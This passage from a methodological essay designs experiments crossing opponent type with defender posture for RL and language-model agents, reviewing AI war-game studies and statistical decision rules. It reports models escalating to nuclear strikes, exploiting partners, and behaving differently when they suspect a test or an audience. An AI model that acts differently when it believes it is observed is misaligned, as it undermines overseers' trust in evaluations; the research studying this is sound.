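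An opponent also has to learn fear from experience. If it meets only defenders that never strike first, it will learn that q, the chance of a first strike, is zero. For the security-seeker, holding back would then be worth 0 and attacking a firm defender would be worth −4.2 (its G of −1, minus an expected 3.2 from resistance). The experimenter would therefore find no spirals, however many games they ran.

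Training therefore has to include some aggressors that look like firm defenders, with the same two guards and the same promise, but that strike first. If half of the agents that look like firm defenders are aggressors, q is 0.5. The security-seeker then loses 5 on average if it holds back and 4.2 if it attacks, so it learns to attack. The main test leaves these aggressors out.

A critic could object, with some justification, that this builds the spiral into the experiment. With these payoffs, the security-seeker attacks firm-looking defenders when more than 42% of them are aggressors, while the secure expansionist does so only when more than 90% are. A reversal appears at any share between these two. The experimenter should report the share used and repeat the test with a lower one, such as 20%, where the model predicts no spiral. If the security-seekers still attack, they are doing so for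 some reason other than fear.

### Who is still learning during the test

*Freezing* an agent means switching off its learning so that its policy stays the same. The conflict rate can measure three different things, depending on which agents the experimenter freezes.

| Opponent | Defender | What the conflict rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Fixed | How a finished policy responds to each posture |
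| Learning | Fixed | Where a posture leads if the defender keeps to it, plus what happens on the way |
| Learning | Learning | What the two learning processes produce together |

The main test should use frozen opponents and fixed defenders. The experimenter can then test the same opponent against both postures, with no memory carried over from the first to the second, and observe its response pattern directly.

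### A frozen opponent knows only what it met in training

Suppose the experimenter trains a secure expansionist against conciliatory defenders only, then stops its learning and pairs it with a firm defender. The expansionist has learned that attacking an unguarded defender is worth 1.8, but it has never encountered two guards. If it stores its estimates in a table that starts at zero, attacking and holding back have equal estimates in this new situation, so it may attack half the time. If it uses a neural network, it may generalize from the unguarded case and attack every time. Either result would look like failed deterrence, although the expansionist has never had a chance to learn what firm defenders do.

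A security-seeker trained in the same way may remain restrained when it faces the firm defender. The experimenter would then see one type always attack and the other never attack, and conclude that posture has no effect.

Research on pricing algorithms shows how large this problem can be. When two learning agents set prices in a simulated market, they often settle on high prices, and economists have asked whether the threat of a price war keeps them there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of such agents, stopped their learning, and then matched each agent with unfamiliar partners. One partner started at a cooperative price but punished undercutting by switching permanently to the competitive price. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut this partner.

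That figure alone does not show that the agents cannot be deterred. They had never met such a partner, and by the end of training they had explored so little that most of their estimates for unusual situations were close to the starting values. Their cooperation also did not carry over to agents from other pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with agents from other pairs.

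Good behaviour with a training partner can also hide differences between agents. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) examined two pairs that had settled on the same high price in training. When one agent from each pair met, several outcomes were possible, but none was that price. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) clustered 500 frozen policies by how they played with their training partner and with a partner that chose the best response to them. One cluster priced competitively, another kept prices high with both partners, and a third kept prices high with the training partner but could be exploited by the best-responding one. The last two clusters are hard to tell apart from their play with training partners alone.

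### Training on a mixture of postures

The remedy is to let every opponent meet every posture before freezing it. For the robot depot, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Train several opponents of each type, each from a different seed. (How many seeds the test needs is a statistical question for later.)
2. At the start of each training game, draw the defender at random from a pool of conciliatory, neutral and firm defenders, plus the aggressors that look firm. Show the opponent the guards and the opening statement before it moves.
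3. Continue until each opponent's attack rate has levelled off against every kind of defender, not just on average.
4. Freeze the opponents, switch off any random exploratory moves, and run the greed and fear probes.
5. Test every opponent under both postures, clearing its memory between runs.

All opponents should train on the same pool, whatever their type. If security-seekers met more aggressors than expansionists did, the two types would differ in experience as well as in payoffs. The pool should also contain enough defenders of each posture. If 5% of 1,000 training games involve firm-looking defenders, the opponent has only 50 games to learn about them.

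An alternative is to train one group of opponents entirely under firmness and another entirely under conciliation, then test each group under its own posture. This measures the effect of training under a single posture, but it doesn't show how any opponent would behave under the other.

There is good evidence that agents trained with a mix of partners can learn to tell them apart. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random, without being told which partner it faced. In a separate run against only the fixed strategies, an agent learned to identify its partner's strategy and find the best response within a single 100-round game.

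A frozen agent can still adapt, because its policy can use the history of the current game. It may therefore behave differently in round 80 than in round 1. In the crossed test, adaptation within a run is part of the opponent's response, but adaptation that carries over from a firm run to a conciliatory one would contaminate the comparison, so the experimenter has to clear the agent's memory between runs.

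With the mixed pool, learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues revealed the partner's identity at the start or removed the fixed strategies. These results concern pairs of learners and may not apply to an opponent facing a script, but they are a reason to reveal the posture in the same way throughout training and testing.

### Ready-made partners in Melting Pot

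*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a public suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments and over 250 test scenarios, which an experimenter can use instead of building everything from scratch. Researchers train a *focal population* of agents in an environment, then test it alongside a *background population* of unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the original suite, rules out learning during the test. The background agents can serve as defenders and the focal agents as frozen opponents.

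Several of the background agents have postures like those in this test. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, some partners always cooperate, some retaliate forever after one or two defections, and some play tit-for-tat. But the payoffs in these games suit only the half of the experiment with expansionist opponents. In both games, exploiting a cooperator yields 5 and mutual cooperation yields 3, so every player is an expansionist. In Chicken, giving way to an aggressor yields 2 and fighting it yields 0, so a player has no reason to attack out of fear.

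The environment *Territory: Rooms* is closer to the robot depot. Each player starts in its own room and earns reward from walls it has painted. Players can break into a neighbour's room, and two hits from a beam remove a player for the rest of the game. Everyone can stay at home in peace, but a player that leaves to invade another room exposes its own to attack. To create a security-seeker, the experimenter could reward a player only for the walls of its own room.

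The existing background agents in *Territory: Rooms* are either very aggressive or do nothing. The idle one is an extreme form of conciliation. The aggressive one is not firm in the sense used here, because it attacks peaceful neighbours, but it could play the aggressor in the training pool. Agapiou and colleagues built some of their other background agents by training simple skills and combining them with if-then rules, such as cleaning a river only when others clean it. The same method could produce a defender that guards its room and attacks only intruders.

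To measure conflict, the experimenter should log each opponent's first unprovoked attack rather than use the suite's standard score. That score is the average reward of the focal agents, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that the organisers of a later contest fixed the scale in advance, so a score above 1 meant beating the best earlier baseline. Neither version counts attacks, and rescaling can make poor results look good. In a coin-collecting game, agents that moved at random did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

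Agapiou and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times per environment, for a billion steps per run. Three runs may be enough for a rough benchmark score, but they would be weak evidence for a reversal.

### When the opponent keeps learning

When a test is meant to show what a posture achieves over a long relationship, the opponent should keep learning while the defender stays fixed. Early results from such a test are easy to misread.

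The secure expansionist has been playing a conciliatory defender and has learned that an attack is worth 1.8. The defender now becomes firm and resists 80% of attacks. A resisted attack brings the opponent −3 and an unresisted one +3, so attacks now average −1.8. If the opponent values restraint at −1, because firm-looking defenders struck first in half of its training games, it would do better to hold back, but it still estimates that an attack is worth 1.8.

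After each attack, the opponent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the result, which is what a learning rate of 0.1 means. In expectation, the first attack lowers the estimate from 1.8 to 1.44 and the second lowers it to about 1.12. After n attacks it is

−1.8 + 3.6 × 0.9ⁿ.

This is −0.98 after 14 attacks and −1.06 after 15. An opponent that always picks the option with the higher estimate attacks 15 times, in expectation, before it holds back. The number varies by chance between runs, and an opponent that met resistance every time would stop after nine.

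An experimenter who watched only the first 20 games would see conflict in 75% of them and might report that firmness does not deter expansionists. Over 1,000 games, the same 15 attacks would give a rate of 1.5%. The early conflict is learning lag, not failed deterrence. Its length depends on the learning rate the experimenter chose, and a rate of 0.01 would extend it to 150 attacks. The experimenter can tell lag from failed deterrence by repeating the test with a different learning rate. Lag will become shorter or longer with the change, whereas an opponent that firmness cannot deter will keep attacking at either rate.

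Lag can also make a posture look better than it is. Suppose a secure expansionist has learned under firmness that attacking is worth −1.8, and the defender then becomes conciliatory. The expansionist is now holding back, so it discovers that attacks are rewarded only by trying them at random. Once restraint looks harmless to it, it needs about seven such trials before attacking looks better. If it experiments in 5% of games, that takes around 140 games, during which conciliation seems to work.

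The security-seeker's fear fades in the same way. It starts with an estimate of −5 for restraint and −4.2 for attacking a firm defender, so it attacks. But this defender never strikes first, so nothing bad follows when the security-seeker happens to hold back. Two peaceful games raise its estimate for restraint to −4.05, which is enough to end the attacks. With 5% experimentation, the spiral lasts about 40 games. Without experimentation, the spiral can last forever, because the security-seeker never sees that restraint is safe.

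If the test runs long enough and the learners experiment somewhat, both types may end up holding back against the firm defender. That would not contradict a reversal among frozen opponents, because the frozen test measures how opponents treat a defender they have just met and cannot distinguish from an aggressor, while the learning test measures how they treat it after it has had time to show that it isn't one. The experimenter should report conflict game by game, start the learners under each posture from copies of the same frozen agent, and decide in advance which later games will be used to calculate the long-run rate.

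The transition can be very slow. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when Calvano and colleagues, in earlier work, gave their pricing agents new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit from high prices fell from 85% of the maximum to about 20%. It partly recovered over tens of thousands of further periods.

### When the defender learns too

If the defender also learns, the experimenter no longer controls its posture. The experimenter can make it firm at the start, but it will drift towards whatever its rewards favour against that opponent. As with the reciprocating posture, the two types of opponent will then face different behaviour, so comparing their conflict rates will not isolate the effect of firmness.

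An *opponent-shaping* agent learns how its own moves change what its partner learns, and uses this to steer the partner. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models by reinforcement in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 point each per round. When one was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply while its partner went on cooperating. The partner almost never defected, so counting its attacks would not reveal that it was being exploited.

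Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how often the shaper's partners cooperated at the start, and the shaper withdrew its own cooperation faster from the more cooperative ones. In a crossed test, the most peaceful opponents would therefore face the harshest defender. But in a stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating, adding a shaper raised both players' earnings from 1.30 to 3.96.

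*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a policy from the effect of changing it. In its prisoner's dilemma experiment, an ordinary learner played 50 matches of 20 rounds against a shaping agent, which revised its policy after every match. By the end, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaping agent in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with the shaping agent's policy frozen, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. Nearly all of the cooperation came from the way the policy changed, so no label such as "firm" or "conciliatory" would describe what the learner was responding to. When a shaping agent played a copy of itself, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds.

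Even the mix of learners in a population can decide the result. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that groups made up only of agents that take their partners' learning into account ended in mutual defection. When the groups also contained ordinary learners, which treat their partners as fixed, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other. An experiment in which both sides learn therefore also tests the effect of the mix of agents in training.

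### How close published work comes to the full crossing

No published study appears to use reinforcement learners to run the full crossing, in which two types of opponent in the same game each face both a conciliatory and a conditionally firm defender. The closest is *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), which paired a standard learner with two versions of the agent it proposes. One version always followed a cooperative policy. The other kept a running total of its losses from its partner's uncooperative moves, punished for a fixed number of steps once the total passed a threshold, and then returned to cooperation.

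In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner exploited the cooperative version, earning 3.7 points per round to its partner's 0.7. With the punishing version, the pair together earned 5.99 points per round out of a possible 6. The result was the same whether Morri and colleagues froze the punishing agent's policies beforehand or let it learn them during play. These results match the deterrence half of the prediction, which concerns an opponent that prefers exploitation to peace.

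Morri and colleagues also used a stag hunt, where players are something like the other opponent type. Each player earns 4 points for mutual cooperation, 3 for abandoning a cooperative partner, and loses 1 if abandoned. Players therefore have no reason to exploit anyone but some reason to be afraid. The pair earned 6.7 points with the cooperative version and 8, the maximum, with the punishing one. Punishment helped in both games, so there was no reversal.

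That is weak evidence against spirals because the punishing agent, like the tit-for-tat partners in the experiments on people, gives a security-seeker little to fear. The opponent type also changed with the game, so either could have caused any difference in the results.

In a third game, two agents picked apples that grew only if someone cleaned a river. The cooperative version did slightly better than the punishing one, with a joint score of 18 ± 5 against 16 ± 2. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. With five runs per pairing and margins this wide, the difference could easily be due to chance.

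## Running the test with language models

A language model already knows what a threat is, so the experimenter can skip most of the training described above. The prompt can supply whatever the opponent still needs to know. For example, it can state that half of the past agents with two guards and this opening statement went on to strike first, which puts q near 0.5. (To keep the statement true, the experimenter has to include such aggressors among the runs and decide beforehand to leave them out of the analysis.)

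The model's knowledge also creates problems. The model may ignore its assigned type, repeat a result from its training data, or behave differently because it recognises a test. It may also react more to a word in the prompt than to the defender's conduct. Recent studies of other questions offer evidence on most of these problems.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both leaders simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with 450 for a limited nuclear strike, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Before acting, each model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intention, which could be a bluff.

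In one scenario, allies were watching the crisis as a test of resolve. How far it escalated depended heavily on who was playing.

| Pairing | Payne's description | Highest escalation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Fast spiral | 850 | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Moderate spiral | 575 | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | No spiral | 125 | 40 turns |

Payne concludes that the players mattered more than the structure of the situation. But each row appears to rest on a single game. The tournament had 21 games. Each pair of models played six, spread over several scenarios, and each model played itself once. Single games can easily differ by chance, especially here, because the program simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one. These accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

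The paper reports no random assignment of type or posture. One state was always the aggressor. Each model played both sides but chose its own conduct, so replacing one model with another changed the player's motives and posture at the same time.

Because the models chose their own actions, the games also lacked conciliation. Eight of the 30 options were concessions or withdrawals, and no model ever picked one. The closest to a conciliatory defender was GPT-5.2 in the scenarios without a deadline, where it showed restraint and lost all four games against other models. Payne argues that this restraint invited aggression. That would make the losses deterrence failures only if the same opponents would have held back against a firmer defender. But when Claude played a copy of itself, the crisis turned nuclear on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. On this thin evidence, Claude looks more like an opponent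 that neither firmness nor conciliation would stop.

Payne also counted 285 conditional threats, and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. This does not show that threats fail, because the models chose when to make them, perhaps mostly when a rival was already escalating, and the paper gives no rate for similar turns without a threat. Historians of deterrence face the same selection problem.

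### One factor at a time

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) varied the description of a crisis in a much larger experiment, in which eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Across 3,604 games, all eight models became more escalatory when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility. In the English-language games, adding text about international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation close to its usual level.

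This is good evidence that framing matters, but the framing was neither an opponent type nor a defender posture. A rise in overall escalation could mean that the coercer acted on the framing or that its targets resisted, and only the second would resemble a spiral. Adl and Williams estimated each model's preferences, such as self-interest and reciprocity, from its choices. A crossed test cannot use these estimates as types, because they come from the same behaviour that the types are supposed to explain.

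SODE, the set of tests by Jung and colleagues described earlier, controlled the partner's posture. Each model played 50 games against each generous or extortionate script. But every model had the same payoffs, which rewarded exploiting a cooperator, so none was a security-seeker. An extortionate partner also differs from a firm one because it takes advantage of cooperation, whereas a firm partner leaves cooperation unpunished.

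Other researchers have varied type through instructions. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* gave four small models 20 life stories, including a car salesman who always looks out for his own profit and a student who refuses to exploit anyone. Each model played 15-round games in which each player chose whether to split or steal a prize. Both players split in about 74% of rounds, and this was the most common outcome for every group of personas, including the self-interested one. The partner was another language model with no set policy, and the paper recommends fixing the partner's policy in future work.

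In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues told each of two players that it was either "cooperative" or "selfish" and ran every combination, so the labels were crossed. The labels affected the final payoffs, but they did not change what a player gained from each outcome, and a "selfish" partner could still behave as it liked.

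*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) went further by giving agents one of three objectives: to maximise their payoff, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to deceive where it helped. The agents wrote programs to play for them and could read each other's code from earlier rounds. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, while cooperative ones mostly built defences. But each partner's objective shaped its conduct, so posture did not vary independently of the partner's motives.

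| Study | What the researchers varied | What a crossed test would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Models, scenarios and deadlines | Assigned types and assigned postures |
| Adl and Williams | Models, languages and the framing of the crisis | Assigned types and assigned postures |
| Jung and colleagues | The partner's posture | A security-seeking type and a conditionally firm partner |
| *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* | The player's persona | A partner with a fixed posture |
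| Proverbio and colleagues | Both players' labels | Payoffs that match the labels and a fixed posture |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Both players' objectives | A posture independent of the partner's objective |

None of these studies crosses opponent type with defender posture. Phelps and Russell came closer in 2023 by pairing GPT-3.5 in several roles with scripted partners, but they set the roles only through instructions, and their game measured cooperation rather than attack.

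### Keeping the model in its role

The persona results suggest that a model's habits can override its assigned type. Two of the four models in the split-or-steal game almost always cooperated, whichever life story they were given. Payne found something similar with stronger models, which played either a cautious leader or an unpredictable, risk-tolerant one. Each model kept its characteristic style whichever leader it played.

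A model can also keep to its role in one setting but not in another. The median score of GPT-5.2's highest move in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the difference. Even so, an experimenter who probed GPT-5.2 without a deadline and then ran the main test with one could be testing a different type of opponent.

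How much a model distorts the results by dropping its role depends on when it does so. If it refused to attack in 30% of runs, whatever the defender did, then under the invented rates used earlier, security-seekers would attack 14% of conciliatory defenders and 35% of firm ones, and expansionists would attack 49% and 28%. The effect of firmness on each type's attack rate would shrink from 30 percentage points to 21 but keep its sign.

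Now suppose the model drops its role only when it reads the firm defender's warning, because the warning triggers a trained habit of calming things down. The security-seekers' rate would then rise by only 15 points under firmness, from 20% to 35%, while the expansionists' would fall by 42 points, from 70% to 28%. Firmness would appear to deter more and provoke less than it does with opponents that stay in role.

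To check for this, the experimenter can copy a run at several points, including just after the warning, and give the copies the greed and fear probes. A model that passes at the start but fails after the warning has not kept its type. The first remedy is to set the type through payoffs, as described earlier, rather than through adjectives such as "selfish". If the model still does not attack when its payoffs clearly favour attacking, the experimenter needs to use a different model or train this one further, and then probe again.

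### A model that has read the theory

Jervis's argument is decades old, so models were probably trained on many summaries of it. In one of the nuclear games, Claude described the crisis as "a classic security dilemma spiral" and chose to de-escalate. In another, it noted a dangerous spiral and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Knowing the theory evidently does not always lead to the same response, but it could still affect the test's result.

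Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that some historical grounding is useful, that the models' styles persisted on both sides, and that the same prompts produced very different behaviour from different models. The last point shows that the setting did not determine the outcome, but the models could still have drawn different lessons from the same books rather than reasoning from the situation alone.

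The prompt may also state the theory being tested. In the scenario behind the spiral comparison, both leaders read that backing down would look weak and cause allies to defect, which is close to stating the deterrence model as fact. In another scenario, they read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation, which builds in the fear that drives a spiral. The prompt in a crossed test should state what each side can do and what it would gain or lose, and leave the opponent to work out what restraint or firmness means.

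Removing familiar words helps, but a model may still recognise the game from its structure. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict which would always cooperate with a cooperative partner. The model o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time with the original names and 84.2% after the researchers scrambled nearly every meaningful name in the code. Renaming "attack" as "Option A" is therefore unlikely to hide a well-known game from a capable model.

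A better safeguard is to add opponents for which the textbook answer doesn't match the payoffs. The next table uses the payments from the earlier game with fines. The first opponent is the insecure expansionist. The second is the security-seeker, except that it earns $0.33 instead of losing $1.00 if the defender exploits it, so it has little to fear.

| Opponent | Gain from attacking, conciliation → firmness | A model following the payoffs | A model repeating the textbook |
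|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure expansionist | +$0.28 → +$0.43 | Attacks both defenders | Holds back from the firm defender |
| Security-seeker with little to fear | −$0.41 → −$0.57 | Holds back from both | Attacks the firm defender |

If a model shows the expected reversal with the main opponents but follows the last column with these two, it is probably responding to the labels "greedy" and "peaceful" rather than to its incentives. The experimenter should first check that the model can calculate the gains correctly, because poor arithmetic could produce the same mistakes.

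### A model that recognises the test

None of the studies above measured whether the models knew they were in an experiment, but some of the models' reasoning suggests that they did. While playing a national leader, Claude justified an aggressive opening partly on the grounds that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again", and a real leader would not refer to a scenario. Knowing that a situation is not real could strongly affect how models behave. In the survival experiment described earlier, GPT-4o attacked far less often when the prompt called the situation a game.

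Models can choose differently when they believe others will see their choice. Jung and colleagues told models either that their choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it. Visibility raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points in the reasoning models and 4 points in the others. A model that suspects researchers are watching might behave better for a similar reason, although the audience in this experiment was other players.

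A model that recognizes it is being tested can bias a crossed test in either direction. If it takes the defender for a harmless script, it has no first strike to guard against, so spirals disappear. If it infers that the researchers hope to find a reversal, it may produce one.

To find out what a model suspects, the experimenter can question a copy of each finished run. The first question should be open, such as "What do you think was happening here?", because asking directly about a test may suggest the idea to the model. The experimenter can then ask what result the researchers expected. The experimenter should compare the answers across the four cells, since a defender that issues formal warnings may seem more artificial than one that does not. The experimenter should keep runs in which the model guesses correctly in the analysis, for the same reason as runs in which it misses the posture.

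A correct guess does not show that the model acted on it. To measure how much expectations matter, the experimenter can run extra games and tell some opponents that the researchers expect firmness to provoke attacks, and others that the researchers expect it to prevent them. Suppose firmness raises the security-seekers' attack rate by 36 points in the first group and 24 in the second. Expectations then shift the effect by about 6 points in either direction, which is too little to explain a 30-point effect. If the second group showed no increase, the experimenter could not rule out that the original spiral came from opponents doing what they thought the researchers expected.

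Making the task less like an experiment should also help. The opponent could manage a delivery fleet for a whole working day, with the charging bays as one problem among several. This conflicts with the advice to use neutral labels, because a realistic story brings more associations, but an abstract table of payoffs looks like a test. Running both versions makes sense, because a reversal that appears in both is hard to attribute to either the associations or the artificial setting.

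### Wording that outweighs posture

Models can answer the same question differently each time they are asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise governments in various nuclear scenarios and posed each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. One run per cell therefore cannot establish a model's response pattern.

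Country names affected the models' answers more than dramatic language did. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most 8 points for any model. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be reasonable, because real nuclear doctrines differ. A crossed test doesn't need these associations, so its agents should have invented names with no history.

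The language of the prompt also affects results. Proverbio and colleagues found that payoffs changed when they translated the same games into French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English with Vietnamese and found that changing the language sometimes had as large an effect as switching models. Both studies used models now well out of date, so the size of the effect may have changed.

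Huynh and colleagues also used neutral labels, calling defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B". Experiments with such labels should randomise the order of the actions, because some models favour a position in the list. In two-option questions about arms control, Jensen and colleagues found that Llama chose whichever option came second 65% of the time. If attacking always came second, a model with this bias would look aggressive.

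The main way to check for effects of wording is to write several versions of the text that all opponents read and use each version in all four cells. The invented attack rates below show why.

| Version of the shared text | Security-seeker, conciliation → firmness | Expansionist, conciliation → firmness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% → 50% | 70% → 40% |
| Commercial | 10% → 30% | 55% → 30% |
| Military | 45% → 70% | 85% → 65% |

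Military language makes both types more aggressive. Against a conciliatory defender, it raises the security-seekers' rate by 35 points over the commercial version, a larger change than posture produces in any row. The reversal still appears in all three versions because each comparison holds the wording constant.

Suppose the experimenter describes the conciliatory defender in commercial language and the firm one in military language, which can easily happen when trying to make each posture vivid. Between the conciliatory and firm conditions, the security-seekers' rate now rises from 10% to 70% and the expansionists' from 55% to 65%. Firmness appears to provoke both types, so the reversal disappears.

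The wording must differ somewhat because a firm defender issues a warning and a conciliatory one does not. To separate the warning from the conduct behind it, the experimenter can add runs in which neither defender speaks. The opponent instead reads how often each type of defender has resisted an attack and how often it has struck first. If firmness has the same effects in these silent runs, the opponents are responding to the danger and the likely punishment. If the effects vanish, they came from the warning, and the experimenter should test several phrasings of it before drawing conclusions about firmness in general.

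## Deciding what counts as a reversal and how many runs it takes

Each of the four measured conflict rates will differ somewhat from the true rate by chance. For example, if the true rate is 50%, 40 runs will produce fewer than 14 conflicts or more than 26 about 4% of the time. The experimenter therefore needs a rule, written down before the first run, for deciding which patterns are too strong to attribute to chance.

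### The decision rule

A result counts as a reversal only if firmness significantly raises the conflict rate among security-seekers and significantly lowers it among expansionists. "Significantly" means that an effect this large would rarely appear by chance if the true effect were zero.

Here is an invented result from 40 runs per cell. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a simple effect, it is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n, where p₁ and p₂ are the two conflict rates and n is the number of runs per cell.

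| | Conflicts under conciliation | Conflicts under firmness | Effect of firmness | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 | +30 points | 10.1 | +2.96 |
| Expansionist | 28 of 40 | 24 of 40 | −10 points | 10.6 | −0.94 |
| Interaction | | | 40 points | 14.7 | 2.73 |

An ordinary test treats an estimate as significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The interaction is significant (p = 0.006), and the two effects have the predicted signs. But the true effect of firmness on expansionists could plausibly be anywhere from −31 to +11 points, so firmness may not deter them at all. The experimenter can report that firmness affects the two types differently, but not that its effect reverses. Van Lange and Visser's experiment with prosocials and competitors also found a significant interaction without a reversal.

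A result that is significant for one type but not the other is even weaker evidence. Suppose firmness raises conflict by the same amount for both types, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Half of such experiments will find a significant effect for only one type. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain that inferring a difference from this pattern is safe only if the tests are certain to detect every real effect. Otherwise, the nonsignificant result could mean that the test missed a real effect.

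### Why two tests need no correction

The rule for a reversal uses two tests but does not need the usual correction for running several. That correction makes each test stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

The reason is that there is no reversal if firmness fails to provoke security-seekers, fails to deter expansionists, or both. Suppose it fails to deter expansionists. However strongly it provokes security-seekers, the experimenter will wrongly declare a reversal only if the expansionist test gives a false alarm, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring the security-seeker test to succeed as well cannot raise that figure. The same argument applies if firmness fails to provoke security-seekers.

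Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. *Intersection-Union Tests* (Berger, 2016) says the method suits cases where the hypothesis to be rejected is a union of several possibilities. A correction would be needed if *either* result were enough to claim success, since two independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm 9.75% of the time. *Simultaneous inference of correlated marginal tests using intersection-union or union-intersection test principle* (2021) draws the same contrast and adds that the intersection-union test also works when the tests are correlated.

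The theory predicts the direction of each effect, so each test can be one-sided, with a cut-off of 1.64 standard errors. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) show in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* that this cut-off is also enough for testing whether two effects share a sign, when the two estimates come from separate samples. Economists had previously corrected for two tests and required 1.96 standard errors from each estimate.

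The rule is cautious when firmness has little effect on either type of opponent. If it has no effect on either, both tests will give false alarms in the predicted directions in only one of every 400 experiments, far below the permitted 5%. This caution also makes the rule unlikely to detect small reversals. To recover some of that sensitivity, Miller and colleagues proposed an alternative test that sorts the estimates into bins by size and declares a reversal whenever the signs differ and both estimates fall in the same bin. Its false-alarm rate is 5% wherever at least one true effect is zero, but they advise against using it because it would declare a reversal even if the two estimates were each only a hundredth of a standard error from zero, on opposite sides.

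### The Gail-Simon test

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment might help some patients and harm others. According to Hudson and Shojaie, their most widely used test is one Gail and Simon published in 1985. It measures how far the estimated effects are from the nearest set of effects that do not have opposite signs. With two groups, the statistic is zero if both estimates have the same sign. Otherwise, the experimenter divides each estimate by its standard error, squares the results and takes the smaller one. In the invented result above, the statistic is 0.94², or 0.89, which gives a p-value of 0.17.

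The 5% cut-off for this statistic is 2.71, the square of 1.645, so each effect must pass the same threshold in the Gail-Simon test as under the one-sided rule. But the Gail-Simon test counts a reversal in either direction. It would count one if firmness calmed the security-seekers and provoked the expansionists, even though that result would contradict both of Jervis's models. The crossed test should therefore use the one-sided rule and report a reversal in the wrong direction as a surprise.

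A test with two ways to succeed can use the same cut-off as a test with one. Miller and colleagues explain that false alarms are most likely when one true effect is zero and the other is very large. The sign of the large effect is then not in doubt, so a false alarm can occur only if the estimate of the zero effect strays too far in one particular direction.

The tests diverge once there are more than two types. If the experimenter adds the insecure expansionist, the formula in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, raises the cut-off to 4.23, or 2.06 standard errors for a type that responds in the opposite direction to the other two. This version tests whether *any* of the three types respond in opposite directions. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that on data Gail and Simon analysed, their test gives a p-value of 0.088 and a newer test gives 0.040.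 Kim (2026), in *Testing Sign Agreement*, offers two tests that handle any number of groups and correlated estimates. With two uncorrelated groups, the simpler one is always more powerful. An experimenter who chose in advance to compare the security-seeker with the secure expansionist can leave the third type out of the decision rule.

### Changing the scale

The conflict rate is only an indirect measure of the opponent's incentive to attack. The earlier model linked the two with a logistic curve, but nobody knows the shape of the curve for a real agent.

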